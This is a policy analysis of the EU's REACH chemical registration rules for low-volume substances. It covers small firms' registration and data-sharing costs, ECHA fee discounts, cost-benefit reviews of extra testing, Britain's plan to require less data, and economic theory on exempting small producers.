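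At 1–10 tonnes, RPA's simulated small firms paid a median of €4,409 each, while the five SMEs in the survey reported €20,000. Those SMEs had registered five years before they had to, and they may have joined complicated dossiers that larger producers had drawn up for higher tonnage bands. Under the assumptions used for the break-even calculation in the previous section (ten years of sales, a 10% margin and a 5% discount rate), a company needs sales of about €5,700 a year to recover €4,409 and about €26,000 a year to recover €20,000. What a company pays depends largely on the terms on which it can share a dossier.

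### Joint registration and letters of access

Companies that make or import the same substance form a group to share data. One of them, the lead registrant, submits a joint dossier with the hazard data. The others refer to this dossier and add information about themselves and their uses. Members that did not pay for the original studies buy a letter of access, which gives them the right to rely on the data. Its price usually includes a share of the cost of running the group.

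REACH requires cost sharing to be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory, but it left companies to choose the formula. Many groups divided administrative costs equally. Contacting a company and signing a contract takes about as much work whatever the company's volume, so equal division has some logic, but it can be very expensive for the smallest member.

The European Commission's 2015 study gives the hypothetical example of five companies that make 2,000, 1,000, 200, 20 and 2 tonnes a year. Their joint registration costs €200,000, including €110,000 for administration. If they split the administration equally, each pays €22,000 for it, which is €11 per kilogram of one year's output for the smallest company and about one cent for the largest. Under another formula, they split only €10,000 equally and divide the rest in proportion to the lowest tonnage in each company's band. The smallest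 company then pays about €2,100 in total and the two largest about €92,000 each. REACH requires less data at low volumes to keep costs down, but the way companies agree to share costs can undo much of the saving.

Two other common rules worked against small firms. Under Cefic's model agreement, a company with several subsidiaries bought only one letter of access for all of them. In one case, 22 registrants belonged to 11 enterprises. If a cost is split 11 ways instead of 22, a firm with no subsidiaries pays twice as much. Many groups of registrants also charged latecomers an extra 10% of the original price for every year since the first registration, so a letter that cost €20,000 in 2010 would cost €36,000 in 2018. Early registrants defended the surcharge as compensation for money they had tied up, but inflation over those years had never exceeded 3.1%. The surcharge was highest for companies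 with the latest deadline, which REACH had given to low-volume producers to help them.

SMEs also complained that sellers priced old studies as if they were new, and that nobody explained how the price of a letter of access was set. Of 27 national authorities, 22 had heard complaints that members of these groups asked too much for data. ECHA's Board of Appeal found the yearly surcharge discriminatory, but consultants reported that groups kept using it, even in new agreements. Small firms could bring their own appeals, though CSES and its partners thought the procedure too formal for many of them. In January 2016 the Commission adopted a further regulation on data sharing, meant to make the terms fairer and more transparent.

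Companies can share costs only if others are registering the same substance. About half of the substances registered at 100–1,000 tonnes had a single registrant, and the consultancies expected even fewer companies per substance in the lower bands, where many products are specialities. One large manufacturer had about 45 substances to register by 2018. When it asked the other members of its groups whether they would join, fewer than 2% said they might. It expected to pay for most of the studies alone, at about €70,000 for a dossier at 1–10 tonnes and €250,000 at 10–100 tonnes.

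### Withdrawals and the missing substances

Of 281 companies that answered the question online, 31% said that substances they used or sold had gone off the market because of the 2013 deadline. The share was 36% among SMEs and 25% among large firms. These percentages count companies rather than substances, so they cannot be used to test the Commission's forecast that 1–2% of substances would disappear.

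According to ECHA's records, companies had announced that they would register 3,103 substances by the 2013 deadline but had not registered 933 of them when it passed. They also registered 828 substances that nobody had announced, so the net shortfall was 105 substances, or about 3% of the number announced. Some of the 933 may have stayed on the market in a lower tonnage band with a later deadline.

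Cost was the main reason for dropping substances at 47.5% of SMEs and 34.7% of large firms. Other firms dropped substances because they were hazardous or to simplify their product range.

The effects varied widely among the 31 companies that gave follow-up answers. A medium-sized firm planned to drop 60 of its 150 dyes without much loss of business. A very small importer had lost about five substances and with them 20% of its turnover. Another small company stopped supplying a substance to a customer that depended on it for an ageing technology, and never learned what the customer did next. The Commission had feared this kind of loss in 2003, but there are too few cases here to tell how common it was.

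Some companies kept their substances but reduced the volume. A small manufacturer held two products below 100 tonnes to postpone registration until 2018, which cut their sales volumes by 20–50% and the company's turnover by 2–3%. A large company split its production and imports between two legal entities. Both moves are lawful, unlike under-reporting tonnage, and both reduce the data a company must supply without making the substance less hazardous.

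Companies registered far fewer substances for the 2018 deadline than expected. The European Commission's consultants had started from 25,000 substances in the two lowest bands and assumed that companies would withdraw about 3,500, leaving some 21,500 to register. ChemSec counted 21,601 registered substances in total, including newly invented ones, and about 8,300 of these had been registered by the first two deadlines. So at most about 13,300 came from the two lowest bands, at least 8,000 fewer than expected.

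The 8,000 substances cannot all be attributed to registration costs. The figure of 25,000 comes from estimates made before REACH, when nobody had a reliable count of low-volume substances. Some substances may have left the market years earlier, and companies could avoid registration by staying below one tonne. One very small importer said about 40 of its substances were close to that threshold.

Poor coordination may also have kept the number of registrations down. Before the deadline, 60% of the companies asked did not expect to lead any registration in 2018, and several complained that other members of their groups did not reply. A substance can therefore go unregistered even if its producers could together afford the dossier. Costs probably made companies more reluctant to lead, since a lead registrant may have to pay for studies that nobody else wants to share.

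The last deadline also cost less than the consultants' worst case of €1.36 billion. Subtracting the €2.3–2.6 billion spent on the first two deadlines from ChemSec's total leaves €0.4–0.7 billion, at most about half that figure. Low turnout explains part of the difference, and companies probably also replaced more tests with predictions and data on similar substances than the consultants had assumed in that case.

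### The fee schedule

ECHA charges for most registrations. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 340/2008* (2008) sets the fees according to tonnage, company size and whether the company registers jointly or alone. The table gives the current fees for a joint registration. A company that registers alone, or submits some of its hazard data separately, pays about a third more.

| Yearly volume | Large firm | Medium firm | Small firm (under 50 staff) | Micro firm (under 10 staff) |
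|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tonnes | €1,558 | €848 | €457 | €65 |
| 10–100 tonnes | €4,190 | €2,279 | €1,227 | €175 |
| 100–1,000 tonnes | €11,204 | €6,094 | €3,282 | €469 |
| Over 1,000 tonnes | €30,202 | €16,428 | €8,846 | €1,264 |

A micro firm therefore pays less to register its highest-tonnage product than a large firm pays for a substance in the lowest band. In the earlier example, the firm with 30 employees and a 2,000-tonne solvent saves €21,356. The chemical group with a 5-tonne dye pays the full rate, which is only €1,558.

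SMEs have paid lower fees from the start. In 2013, the EU cut their fees further while raising standard fees for inflation. In its draft of that change, the European Commission explained that SMEs faced "numerous practical challenges" with registration and that it wanted to rebalance fees between companies of different sizes.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025) widened the gap between standard and SME fees again. It raised standard fees by 19.5%, to match inflation between 2021 and 2023, and left SME fees unchanged. As a result, the discount rose from 35% to about 46% for medium firms, from 65% to about 71% for small firms and from 95% to about 96% for micro firms. According to CosmeticOBS's *An Implementing Regulation amends the ECHA fee system*, a trade press report, the increase responded to ECHA's lower and less predictable fee income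 since the 2018 deadline. Large firms are therefore paying more to help support the agency, while inflation reduces the real value of small firms' fees.

Britain, which has run its own version of REACH since it left the EU, introduced a flat registration fee in 2025. A flat fee fits the view that a company should pay for the work its application causes, whatever its sales. The EU's fees reflect ability to pay, since a large firm pays 19 times as much in the highest tonnage band as in the lowest. If total fee income stays the same, a flat fee shifts costs from high-volume products to low-volume ones. The fees are small compared with the cost of data, but the change conflicts with the reasoning behind the tonnage bands.

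### Checking who is small

A discount of up to 96% gives companies a reason to call themselves small. Until now they have declared their own size when they register, and ECHA has been able to ask for proof afterwards. A company that cannot prove its claim must pay the rest of the full fee and an administrative charge. ECHA's *SME verification only one administrative charge for joint application for authorisation* (2024) defines the financial gain from a wrong declaration as the fees the company avoided by giving false or incomplete information.

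Firms can easily make honest mistakes about whether they qualify as SMEs because the EU definition also takes account of linked and partner companies. A firm with 20 employees can lose its discount if it belongs to a large group. Some national authorities told CSES and its partners that this was unfair to firms whose parent company gave them no support. But if the definition ignored these links, a large group could place each of its products in a small subsidiary and pay the lowest fee for all of them.

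From 5 February 2027, ECHA will check a company's size before it submits a registration. Companies must apply for the check at least two months in advance to get the discount, according to the Mondaq legal news report *European Commission changes to SME verification coming in 2027*. The early check protects small firms from an unexpected bill years later, but a firm in a hurry to launch a product may have to choose between the discount and an earlier start.

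### How much do lower fees help?

Reduced fees save small firms the smallest share of their registration costs at 1–10 tonnes, where the Commission was most worried about withdrawals. In that band, a small firm pays €1,101 less than a large one, which is 5.5% of the median registration cost that SMEs reported in the survey. The saving rises to 6.6% of the median cost at 10–100 tonnes, 16% at 100–1,000 tonnes and 27% above 1,000 tonnes. These percentages are probably a little too high because they compare today's fees with costs from 2013.

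On the same assumptions as before, the €1,101 discount lowers the yearly sales that a substance needs to break even by about €1,400. Few substances will have sales within that narrow range. The discount matters more to a firm with dozens of products, but it does not reduce that firm's main expense, which is letters of access. One very small importer had about 80 important substances, most of them at 1–10 tonnes, and a turnover below €3 million. It said that it could not afford letters of access for even a tenth of them, and it expected the letters for just eight to cost hundreds of thousands of euros. Without any discount, the fees for all 80 would come to roughly €140,000 today, and the micro rate would remove nearly all of this.

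A 2014 ECHA report, cited by the European Commission, found that fees sometimes made up half or more of the cost of registration, especially for simple dossiers and smaller firms. This is compatible with the survey's average of 14%, which refers to substances at 100–1,000 tonnes. A company that already has the data it needs and does its own paperwork may pay little besides the fee. A discount then removes much of the cost, but such a company was already less likely to withdraw its product.

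The discounts also weaken the fee waiver for companies in the lowest tonnage band that submit the full data set. In a joint registration, the waiver saves a large firm €1,558 but a micro firm only €65, because the micro firm's fee is already heavily discounted. Even €1,558 would not pay for many tests, but the waiver now gives the smallest firms almost no reward for extra evidence. A direct contribution to the cost of testing would not have this side effect.

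With a fee discount, companies still have to provide the same evidence, but other companies or public funds have to make up the lost income, because ECHA needs enough money to check the dossiers. Reducing the data requirements can save a company far more. For example, lawmakers could move the €97,000 screening test for reproductive harm from the 10–100 tonne band to the next one up. CSES and its partners called this a quick way to cut costs, but warned that it would make it harder to identify substances with unknown effects on reproduction.

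Some tests provide much less information for their cost. Companies must run three laboratory tests for genetic damage on substances in the 10–100 tonne band, and a positive result in any of them leads to further studies that cost about €40,000 or more. A British expert committee found that using three tests instead of two raised the share of rodent carcinogens detected from 73% to 75%, but also raised the share of harmless substances that tested positive from 88% to 95%. The consultancies estimated that dropping the third test would avoid further studies for about 7% of the substances in this band. It was the only cut they found that would save money without losing much protection.

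## Would fuller testing of low-volume chemicals have been worth its cost?

Consultants for the European Commission repeatedly concluded that fuller testing would have been worth its cost. They estimated that extra tests would prevent harm worth at least a hundred times what the tests cost. Those estimates are too uncertain to show which tests are worth having, but they would have to be at least a hundred times too high to reverse the conclusion. The Commission nevertheless put off a decision so that it could check whether small firms could afford the tests, and in April 2026 it decided not to reopen REACH. Britain plans to ask for less data under its own version of the law.

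### The reviews that REACH ordered

The compromise of 2006 left the rules for 1–10 tonnes open to revision. Article 138 of REACH required the Commission to review whether companies should supply more test data in this band, taking account of progress in animal-free tests and computer predictions. The Commission also had to review whether companies should write a chemical safety report, a duty that starts at 10 tonnes. The review of safety reports was due by June 2014 for substances known or presumed to cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction (CMR substances), and by June 2019 for all others.

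The Commission missed both dates. In 2013 it said it knew too little about the effects on innovation and competitiveness to propose a change. The European Commission's *Annex 3* (2018), which describes the evidence behind its second REACH review, lists four studies of the lowest band between 2012 and 2017. RPA did the work in three phases.

One of these studies, from 2015, compared six ways of asking for more data and found that all would be worth their cost. But the European Commission thought that RPA might have underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits to downstream users, the firms that buy and use the chemicals. The Commission drew no firm conclusion about which option was best.

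A 2014 study of safety reports predicted that the lowest tonnage band would contain over 100 CMR substances not yet recognised as such. It estimated that requiring safety reports for them would bring a net benefit of about €16.4 million, because users could more easily comply with other laws on these substances.

### The 2017 simulation

For the third phase, the Commission chose five options. The 2018 deadline had not yet passed, so RPA again simulated registrations, using a Monte Carlo model, which generates many random but plausible cases. According to RPA's own project summary, *REACH Article 138 1-10 tonnes reviews*, the model estimated how many hazardous substances each option would detect, how much disease and environmental damage this would prevent, and what registration would cost companies with several substances.

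The options combined two sets of tests with three rules about who must do them. The environmental set consisted of a toxicity test on fish and a check of whether the substance is toxic, persists in the environment and builds up in living things. The wider set added a test for chromosome damage, tests for poisoning through the skin and by inhalation, and a repeated-dose animal study.

The narrowest rule would apply the extra tests only to substances that already needed the full data set. A second rule would extend the full set to substances with a suspected health or environmental hazard even if their uses were not widespread. The broadest rule would abolish the reduced data set.

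The results in the table come from *Avis relatif à l’Etude d’Impact des modifications des Annexes du Règlement REACH* (2017), in which Anses, France's agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, reviewed RPA's study.

| Extra tests | Substances that need them | Added cost | Benefit | Benefit per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Those that already need full data | €24 million | €33 billion | €1,390 |
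| Environmental | Also those with a suspected hazard but no widespread use | €114 million | €54 billion | €470 |
| Environmental | All | €494 million | €91 billion | €180 |
| Wider set | Also those with a suspected hazard but no widespread use | €531 million | €53 billion | €100 |
| Wider set | All | €1,230 million | €128 billion | €100 |

RPA treated the three most expensive options as equally cost-effective because their cost-benefit ratios all round to 0.01. But the rounding hides a large difference between two of them. Doing the environmental tests on every substance would cost €37 million less than doing the wider set on fewer substances and would bring €38 billion more in benefits, so it is the better choice on these figures.

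The ratios are also a poor guide to how much testing to require. The cheapest option has by far the best ratio, but choosing it over the most expensive would save €1.2 billion and give up €95 billion in benefits. It is better to compare the added costs and benefits of each further step. Once every substance has the environmental tests, the wider set costs another €736 million and brings another €38 billion in benefits, or about €51 for each extra euro spent.

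### Can the benefit figures be right?

The benefits look implausibly large. According to Anses, the cheapest option would identify 30 more persistent, accumulating substances and 1,709 that are acutely toxic to aquatic life. If these account for the whole €33 billion benefit, identifying each one is worth about €19 million. For a substance with one producer selling 10 tonnes a year for 20 years, the avoided damage would be about €96 per kilogram sold. The figure would be lower with several producers, but still high for substances whose newly discovered hazard is mostly toxicity to aquatic life.

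The modelled value of the wider tests also changes oddly between options. Applying them only to the middle group of substances reduced total benefits slightly, from €54.0 billion to €53.1 billion, while applying them to all substances increased benefits by €38 billion. More information should not make the public worse off in one case and so much better off in the other, so the model is weak evidence about which tests to add.

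Anses criticised how RPA estimated costs. RPA assumed that companies would withdraw a substance if updating its dossier cost more than a fixed threshold, which RPA derived from the model behind the Commission's original impact assessment. Anses found no argument showing that companies could afford costs below this threshold but not above it. RPA also lacked market data, so it estimated the commercial value of a withdrawn substance from what registering it would have cost. This method is circular because a more expensive test raises the substance's estimated value.

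Anses nevertheless thought RPA had probably overestimated the costs overall. RPA assumed users would have to reformulate their products whenever a substance left the market, although some could switch to a substitute. It also left several benefits out of its totals, including better control of risks from finished goods. None of the options included tests for cancer or reproductive harm, so none could capture the benefits of finding those hazards directly. Anses supported stricter requirements, though it had seen neither the raw data nor the model.

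One of Anses's objections was that RPA overestimated the costs by assuming that companies would comply fully with the new rules. But poor compliance would also reduce the benefits, because a skipped test reveals no hazard. This could matter a good deal, given how many dossiers in the higher bands failed German checks.

If the true benefits were a hundredth of RPA's estimates, the two options with the wider tests would barely break even, but the three options with only the environmental tests would still be worth their cost. The case for some extra testing is therefore stronger than the case for any particular amount.

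### What companies registered

In the fourth phase of its work, after the 2018 deadline, RPA could use ECHA's records instead of simulated dossiers. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) reports some of the results. By the end of 2019, companies had registered 9,520 substances at 1–10 tonnes, less than half the roughly 20,000 that the Commission had expected in 2003.

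| Substances registered at 1–10 tonnes | Number | CMR substances |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, also registered above 10 tonnes | 3,520 | 209 |
| Full data, registered only at 1–10 tonnes | 5,744 | 85 |
| Physical and chemical data only | 256 | Not given |
| Total | 9,520 | 294 |

Only 256 substances, fewer than 3%, had the reduced data set that negotiators had argued over in 2005 and 2006. Abolishing the reduced set would therefore affect few substances directly, although this was one of the main differences between RPA's five options. Abolition might affect more substances if the full set became more demanding, because some companies that now supply full data voluntarily could otherwise switch to the reduced set.

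The records also show that the low-volume rules limit public knowledge most for the 5,744 substances with no registration at a higher tonnage. Another 3,520 substances have such a registration, which already provides more data.

Of those 5,744 substances, 85 (1.5%) are known CMR substances, compared with 5.9% of the substances that companies also register at higher volumes. Low-volume substances may be less dangerous, but nobody has to test them for cancer or reproductive harm, so some of the difference probably reflects missing tests. The count of 85 includes only recognised hazards, so it can't be used to work out how many remain undiscovered.

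### A safety report for known hazards

The 2020 review considered only whether producers should write safety reports for the 294 CMR substances, so it did not settle whether companies should do more tests. Because the worst hazards of these substances are already known, the benefit of the reports would come mainly from better handling advice.

A company that buys one of the 85 substances registered only at 1–10 tonnes gets a safety data sheet with general information, but must still assess the risks in its own workplace under EU worker safety laws. If the producer wrote a safety report, its customers would get specific instructions for each use and would not all have to repeat the same work.

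The table gives RPA's average costs for a substance registered only at 1–10 tonnes.

| Part of the work | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Describing the substance and its uses | €175 |
| Expanding the summaries of existing studies | €550 |
| Checking the hazard assessment | €225 |
| Screening for persistence and build-up in living things | €750 |
| Assessing exposure and risk for each use | €11,506 |
| Exchanging information with users | €6,034 |
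| Extending the safety data sheet | €930 |

These add up to about €20,000, mostly for desk work. RPA expected the screening to raise suspicions about 2.7% of substances, which would then need follow-up assessments costing an average of €29,000 each. The Commission left this expense out of its total, but it would add only about €67,000 for 85 substances screened.

The average for all 294 substances was lower, at €16,951, because many already had a report that covered some of the uses. Half of the substances would cost less than €12,000 each, and the most expensive would cost €293,000. The total came to just under €5 million, of which producers and importers would pay €3.2 million and users €1.8 million.

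The European Commission then worked out how much each user would have to save to justify the whole cost. It divided the €5 million by the 3,952 users who would have to supply information for new assessments and got €1,261 each. RPA estimated that a user now spends between €1,500 and €3,500 on its own assessment, so the Commission concluded that the savings would cover the cost of the reports even at the low end.

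At the low estimate, this holds only if a producer's report replaces enough of the user's own work to save 84% of the €1,500. At the high estimate, it would have to save 36% of the €3,500. Employers remain responsible for assessing their own workplaces, so a saving of 84% is a lot to expect.

The result also depends on how many customers each producer has. Earlier studies had assumed 20 to 200 users for every substance, regardless of how many companies produced it. RPA instead assumed an average of six users per producer, which is more realistic but still a guess. With three users per producer, the total cost would fall to about €4.1 million, but fewer firms would share the savings. Each firm would then need to save about €2,070, which is more than the low estimate of what each firm spends now.

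The Commission also calculated how much disease the reports would have to prevent to justify their cost. Using estimates of what people would pay to avoid illness or early death, it found that preventing two premature deaths or 13 cases of cancer would justify the full €5 million. Those are small numbers for 294 substances with such serious hazards, but the calculation does not show that the reports would prevent that many. The Commission called this a supporting argument and relied mainly on the savings to users.

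### Worth the cost, but affordable?

In 2018 the European Commission accepted that all the options in RPA's third study had a better ratio of benefits to costs than the existing rules. It still refused to choose one until it had examined whether SMEs in the lowest band could afford to provide more information, and how the costs would affect their competitiveness and capacity to innovate. It also wanted to learn from the 2018 deadline first.

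These positions are compatible because RPA added up gains and losses across society, and the people who gain are often not the ones who pay. A worker who avoids an illness because of a test does not reimburse the company that paid for it. A rule that benefits society as a whole could therefore put a small producer out of business.

But RPA's estimates already partly covered affordability, because they included the lost profits and reformulation costs that withdrawals would cause. If its estimates were right, counting those losses again would exaggerate the case against extra tests. RPA had also found no clear evidence that the costs would be disproportionate for SMEs. The better reason for delay was that its rule for predicting withdrawals had little support, and the 2018 registrations offered a chance to improve it.

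By 2020 the Commission had examined whether companies could afford safety reports, but not whether they could afford extra tests. The reports would affect 929 companies, 163 of them SMEs. SMEs would pay about €0.5 million of the €3.2 million cost to producers and importers. Half of all companies would pay less than €1,050, and 95% would pay less than €12,000. The median cost was somewhat higher for small firms (€1,293) than for large ones (€933). Ten companies would pay more than about €38,000, and one of them was small.

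The European Commission judged the reports affordable for a large majority of companies and called the new duty "highly recommendable". Its figures support the judgement about affordability only roughly, because they do not compare the costs with each company's sales or profits. The Commission could not say how high the cost would have to be for a producer to withdraw a substance, but it acknowledged that withdrawals were possible, especially where one company had to pay for the whole report. On the assumptions used in earlier sections, a sole producer paying the average cost of about €17,000 would need yearly sales of about €22,000 to recover it.

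The Commission put off decisions on safety reports for all other low-volume substances and on extra tests, so a study that found large net benefits in 2017 had led to no change by 2020. The only measure the Commission endorsed cost €5 million and required hardly any new tests.

### The revision that never came

The European Commission published its 2020 review alongside a new chemicals strategy, which promised a limited revision of REACH. The Commission's *REACH revision Public consultation Questionnaire* (2022) listed more demanding registration requirements among the measures under consideration. The Commission repeatedly postponed its proposal for the revision.

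In September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the draft revision. The Commission decided in April 2026 not to reopen the regulation.

The Commission can still change many of the technical requirements by amending the annexes. National governments must support the change and the European Parliament can object, but it does not require a new law. The Commission did this in 2015, when it replaced a two-generation animal study of reproduction with a different one, and in 2016, when it made animal-free tests the standard for skin and eye irritation.

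The Commission could likewise try to add the fish test or the persistence check at 1–10 tonnes. A large increase in this band's data requirements might lead to a legal challenge, because Article 138 refers to changing them through legislative proposals.

The duty to write safety reports is harder to change. The 10-tonne threshold is in Article 14, which only a new law can amend. The April 2026 decision has therefore blocked the cheapest measure, which was also the only one the Commission had publicly recommended. More expensive tests remain possible in principle.

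### Britain's plan to ask for less

When Britain left the EU, its companies' REACH registrations transferred automatically to a new British system, but the data did not. Companies had to send basic details to the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, in 2021 and the full data later. Many would have had to pay again to use studies they had already paid to use in the EU.

The British government estimated that this would cost about £2 billion, roughly what the Commission had forecast in 2003 for registration across the whole EU. It moved the first deadline for full data from October 2023 to October 2026, and in 2025 it proposed delaying it again to 2029. Meanwhile, Defra, the environment department, developed an alternative that would require companies to submit much less hazard data.

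Under the proposed requirements, set out in a table in Defra's *Annex A*, a company would have to provide only a substance's hazard classification and labelling below 10 tonnes. The regulator would see the classification, such as "skin irritant", but not the evidence for it. It could not tell whether a substance without a classification was safe or untested.

Environmental groups such as CHEM Trust objected that the regulator would lack the information it needs to protect people and the environment. This objection is weaker when ECHA already holds a study and has published its results, because making a British company pay to submit it again adds little to what anyone knows. The British plan is therefore easier to defend than the same cut would be in the EU, where the duty may be the only reason a study exists. It is harder to defend for substances sold only in Britain, or when the regulator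 needs the full study rather than a published summary.

Britain also inherited the duty to review safety reports for low-volume substances. *Investigation of the need for CSAs and CSRs* (2023), the government's review, found 262 CMR substances at 1–10 tonnes, 56 of them registered only in that band. From the Commission's cost estimates, it calculated a cost of about £17,200 for each of those 56, £13,500 for each of the others, and £3.7 million in total.

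The British reviewers listed much the same benefits as the Commission but declined to put a value on them. They rejected the Commission's calculation about deaths and cancers because they had no data showing that safety reports would prevent any particular number of cases. They proposed no change because Defra's alternative might alter the data requirements anyway.

Defra's plan could also make safety reports more expensive. The lower figure of £13,500 depends on low-volume producers being able to use hazard assessments from registrations in higher bands. If those registrations contain less data, small producers may have to get the missing information themselves.

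## Should evidence scale with what a product earns or with the harm it could do?

Economic theory offers a good reason to exempt some small producers from evidence duties, which is that producers below a certain size can do so little harm that the duty is not worth its cost. Inability to pay is a much weaker reason. Earnings are a sound basis for a duty only if products that earn little also do little harm. Otherwise, lawmakers do better to consider what a test result would be worth and then decide separately who should pay for the test.

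### Fixed costs and small producers

Some of the cost of complying with a rule usually does not depend on a firm's size. *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) gives the example of a firm that rewrites its job descriptions to comply with a law against hiring discrimination. The work costs the same whether the firm hires ten administrative assistants a year or one every ten years. Bradford cites an estimate that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. Many such estimates rely on what firms report, and firms that want lighter rules have a reason to report high costs. But existing exemptions make the measured gap smaller than it would be if all small firms had to follow the full rules.

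A uniform rule raises costs per unit more for small producers than for large ones. Some small producers close and fewer new ones start up, so the remaining firms face less competition. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, reports that industries with a 10% increase in regulatory restrictions have about 0.5% fewer small firms, with no similar change in the number of large ones. This is a correlation across rules of every kind, so it is weak evidence about any particular duty. Fixed costs can also drive out products that are worth more to users than they cost to make and test, which was the Commission's worry about low-volume chemicals.

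But large firms also pay less per unit for machinery and distribution, and economists rarely ask governments to protect small firms from that disadvantage. Bradford concludes that helping small firms compete is not an economic reason for an exemption. An exemption is efficient only if it increases the net benefit of the rule.

Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, studied tiering, which means setting lighter requirements for smaller firms. In their model, a regulator taxes firms for the harm they cause, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the regulator money. When compliance is cheaper per unit for large firms, a tiered rule can, under certain circumstances, make some people better off than they would be under a uniform rule without making anyone worse off.

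### How small is small enough?

Bradford's own model gives a formula for the size below which a firm should be exempt. A rule has a fixed cost FC and a further cost of α for each unit of size S. It prevents harm worth β per unit. The rule costs more than it is worth if

FC + α × S > β × S

which means that a firm should be exempt if

S < FC ÷ (β − α)

Suppose a set of tests costs €100,000 at any volume, and for each kilogram sold, the resulting precautions cost €10 and prevent €50 of harm. The net benefit is €40 per kilogram, so the threshold is €100,000 ÷ €40, or 2,500 kilograms.

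The formula does not include the producer's earnings, so a firm that sells 2 tonnes should be exempt even if it is very profitable, and a firm that sells 3 tonnes should do the tests even if it can barely afford them. Bradford recommends measuring size by whatever increases the rule's benefits, such as the pollution a factory emits. Sales can be used instead if pollution is hard to measure and rises and falls closely with sales.

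Exemptions also cost money to run, because regulators have to check who qualifies and firms have to find out whether they do. These costs lower the threshold, and if they are high enough, it is better to exempt nobody. Bradford therefore concludes that some exemptions for small firms are efficient and others are not.

### Do small firms do more harm?

Richard Pierce, another American law professor, opposed special treatment for small firms in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998). According to Bradford, Pierce argued that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harms regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions.

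Bradford answers that this would lower the threshold but not remove it. He suggests a curve on which preventable harm grows with the square root of size, so a firm a quarter as large does half as much harm. He also considers the opposite view, which he associates with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, that large firms do disproportionate harm. For that case, he assumes harm grows with the square of size.

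In the example above, the rule prevents harm worth €500,000 for a firm that sells 10 tonnes. If all three versions of the model start from that figure, they give very different thresholds:

| How preventable harm grows | Exempt below |
|---|---|
| With the square root of size (Pierce) | About 440 kg |
| In proportion to size | 2,500 kg |
| With the square of size (Nader) | About 5,600 kg |

The theory supports an exemption in every case, but the right threshold ranges from 440 kilograms to 5.6 tonnes. A lawmaker who knows only what the tests cost cannot tell where in that range to set it.

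Evidence on how much harm small firms do is mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief* describes research on workplace deaths by RAND, an American research institute. It found that sites belonging to small businesses had fewer deaths than sites of the same size belonging to medium-sized companies, although people had long thought that small sites had more deaths than large ones. A rule that lightens duties for small sites would therefore also cover the more dangerous ones, which belong to larger firms. Bradford cites conflicting studies on whether small firms are more or less likely to obey the rules.

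Exemptions can make small firms more harmful. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, notes that exempt firms may do a disproportionate share of harm both because they take fewer precautions and because harmful activity moves to them. Bradford cites a study that found American air quality rules encouraged the growth of small, relatively dirty plants that the rules did not cover. An estimate of harm made before an exemption can therefore be too low, because it leaves out the business that exempt firms will gain.

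### Staying below the threshold

REACH's 10-tonne line gives firms an incentive to stay below it, and other tiered rules can have a similar effect. In *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, Douglas and Land Pejoska find that tiering can increase a rule's net benefit but can also discourage small firms from growing. According to Bradford, Brock and Evans argued that some tiered rules can keep inefficient small firms in business and encourage larger ones to become inefficiently small.

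One of the best-known estimates of what such rules cost comes from France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how firms would have grown without these laws. They found that the cost to affected firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The total loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat less, while small firms gained.

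The figures cover the labour laws as a whole, so they do not show how much moving or removing the threshold would save. They also cannot be applied to chemicals, because a French employer above the threshold faces costs for as long as it employs people, whereas a chemical company that passes 10 tonnes pays mostly for one set of tests. Still, the French result shows that a threshold can have large effects even when the rule it triggers looks cheap, and that small firms can gain at other people's expense.

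Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to stay small by adding duties in several steps. In Bradford's example of disability access rules, small buildings might need only Braille signs, medium-sized ones also flashing alarm lights, and large ones also lifts. Each added duty should bring more benefit than it costs at the size where it begins to apply. More steps mean smaller jumps in cost, but also more thresholds for firms to understand and regulators to police.

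### What is a test worth?

In Bradford's model, the benefit of a rule follows directly from compliance. A toxicity test, however, prevents harm only if somebody acts differently because of the result, for example by restricting a use or giving workers protective equipment.

The value of information is the expected gain from making a better decision because of a test, before subtracting the cost of the test. Suppose a regulator would leave a substance on the market if it had no test result, and would restrict it after a positive one. Then

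value of the test = p × s × H − (1 − p) × f × L

where

- p is the probability, before the test, that the substance is harmful
- s is the probability that the test detects a harmful substance
- H is the harm that a restriction would prevent, minus what the restriction costs
- f is the probability of a false alarm on a harmless substance
- L is the loss from restricting a harmless substance

The test is worth doing if this value exceeds its cost C. The formula includes both mistakes that Leontaridou (2017) warns about in *An economic approach to non-animal toxicity testing for skin sensitisation*. A regulator may allow a hazardous substance, which harms people's health, or may wrongly classify a safe one as hazardous, which deprives people of a useful product. No available test, including animal tests, avoids both mistakes entirely.

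The formula changes if the regulator would restrict an untested substance, because the test's value is then the benefit of the harmless substances it clears minus the harm from the dangerous ones it misses. If no result would change the decision, the test has no value to the regulator. The value of information therefore differs from simple risk proportionality, which would require the most evidence on the most dangerous products. Another study of a known poison may be worth nothing if everyone who handles it already takes full precautions.

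Some expensive tests fail this standard even for substances that many people encounter. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, describe a classic analysis which found that cancer studies that follow rodents for their whole lives were not cost-effective for most chemicals. Other tests may still be worthwhile. Omenn and Lave (1986), in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity*, observed that most chemicals people encounter had never been properly tested for cancer, and argued that laboratory tests without live animals were already accurate enough to screen them.

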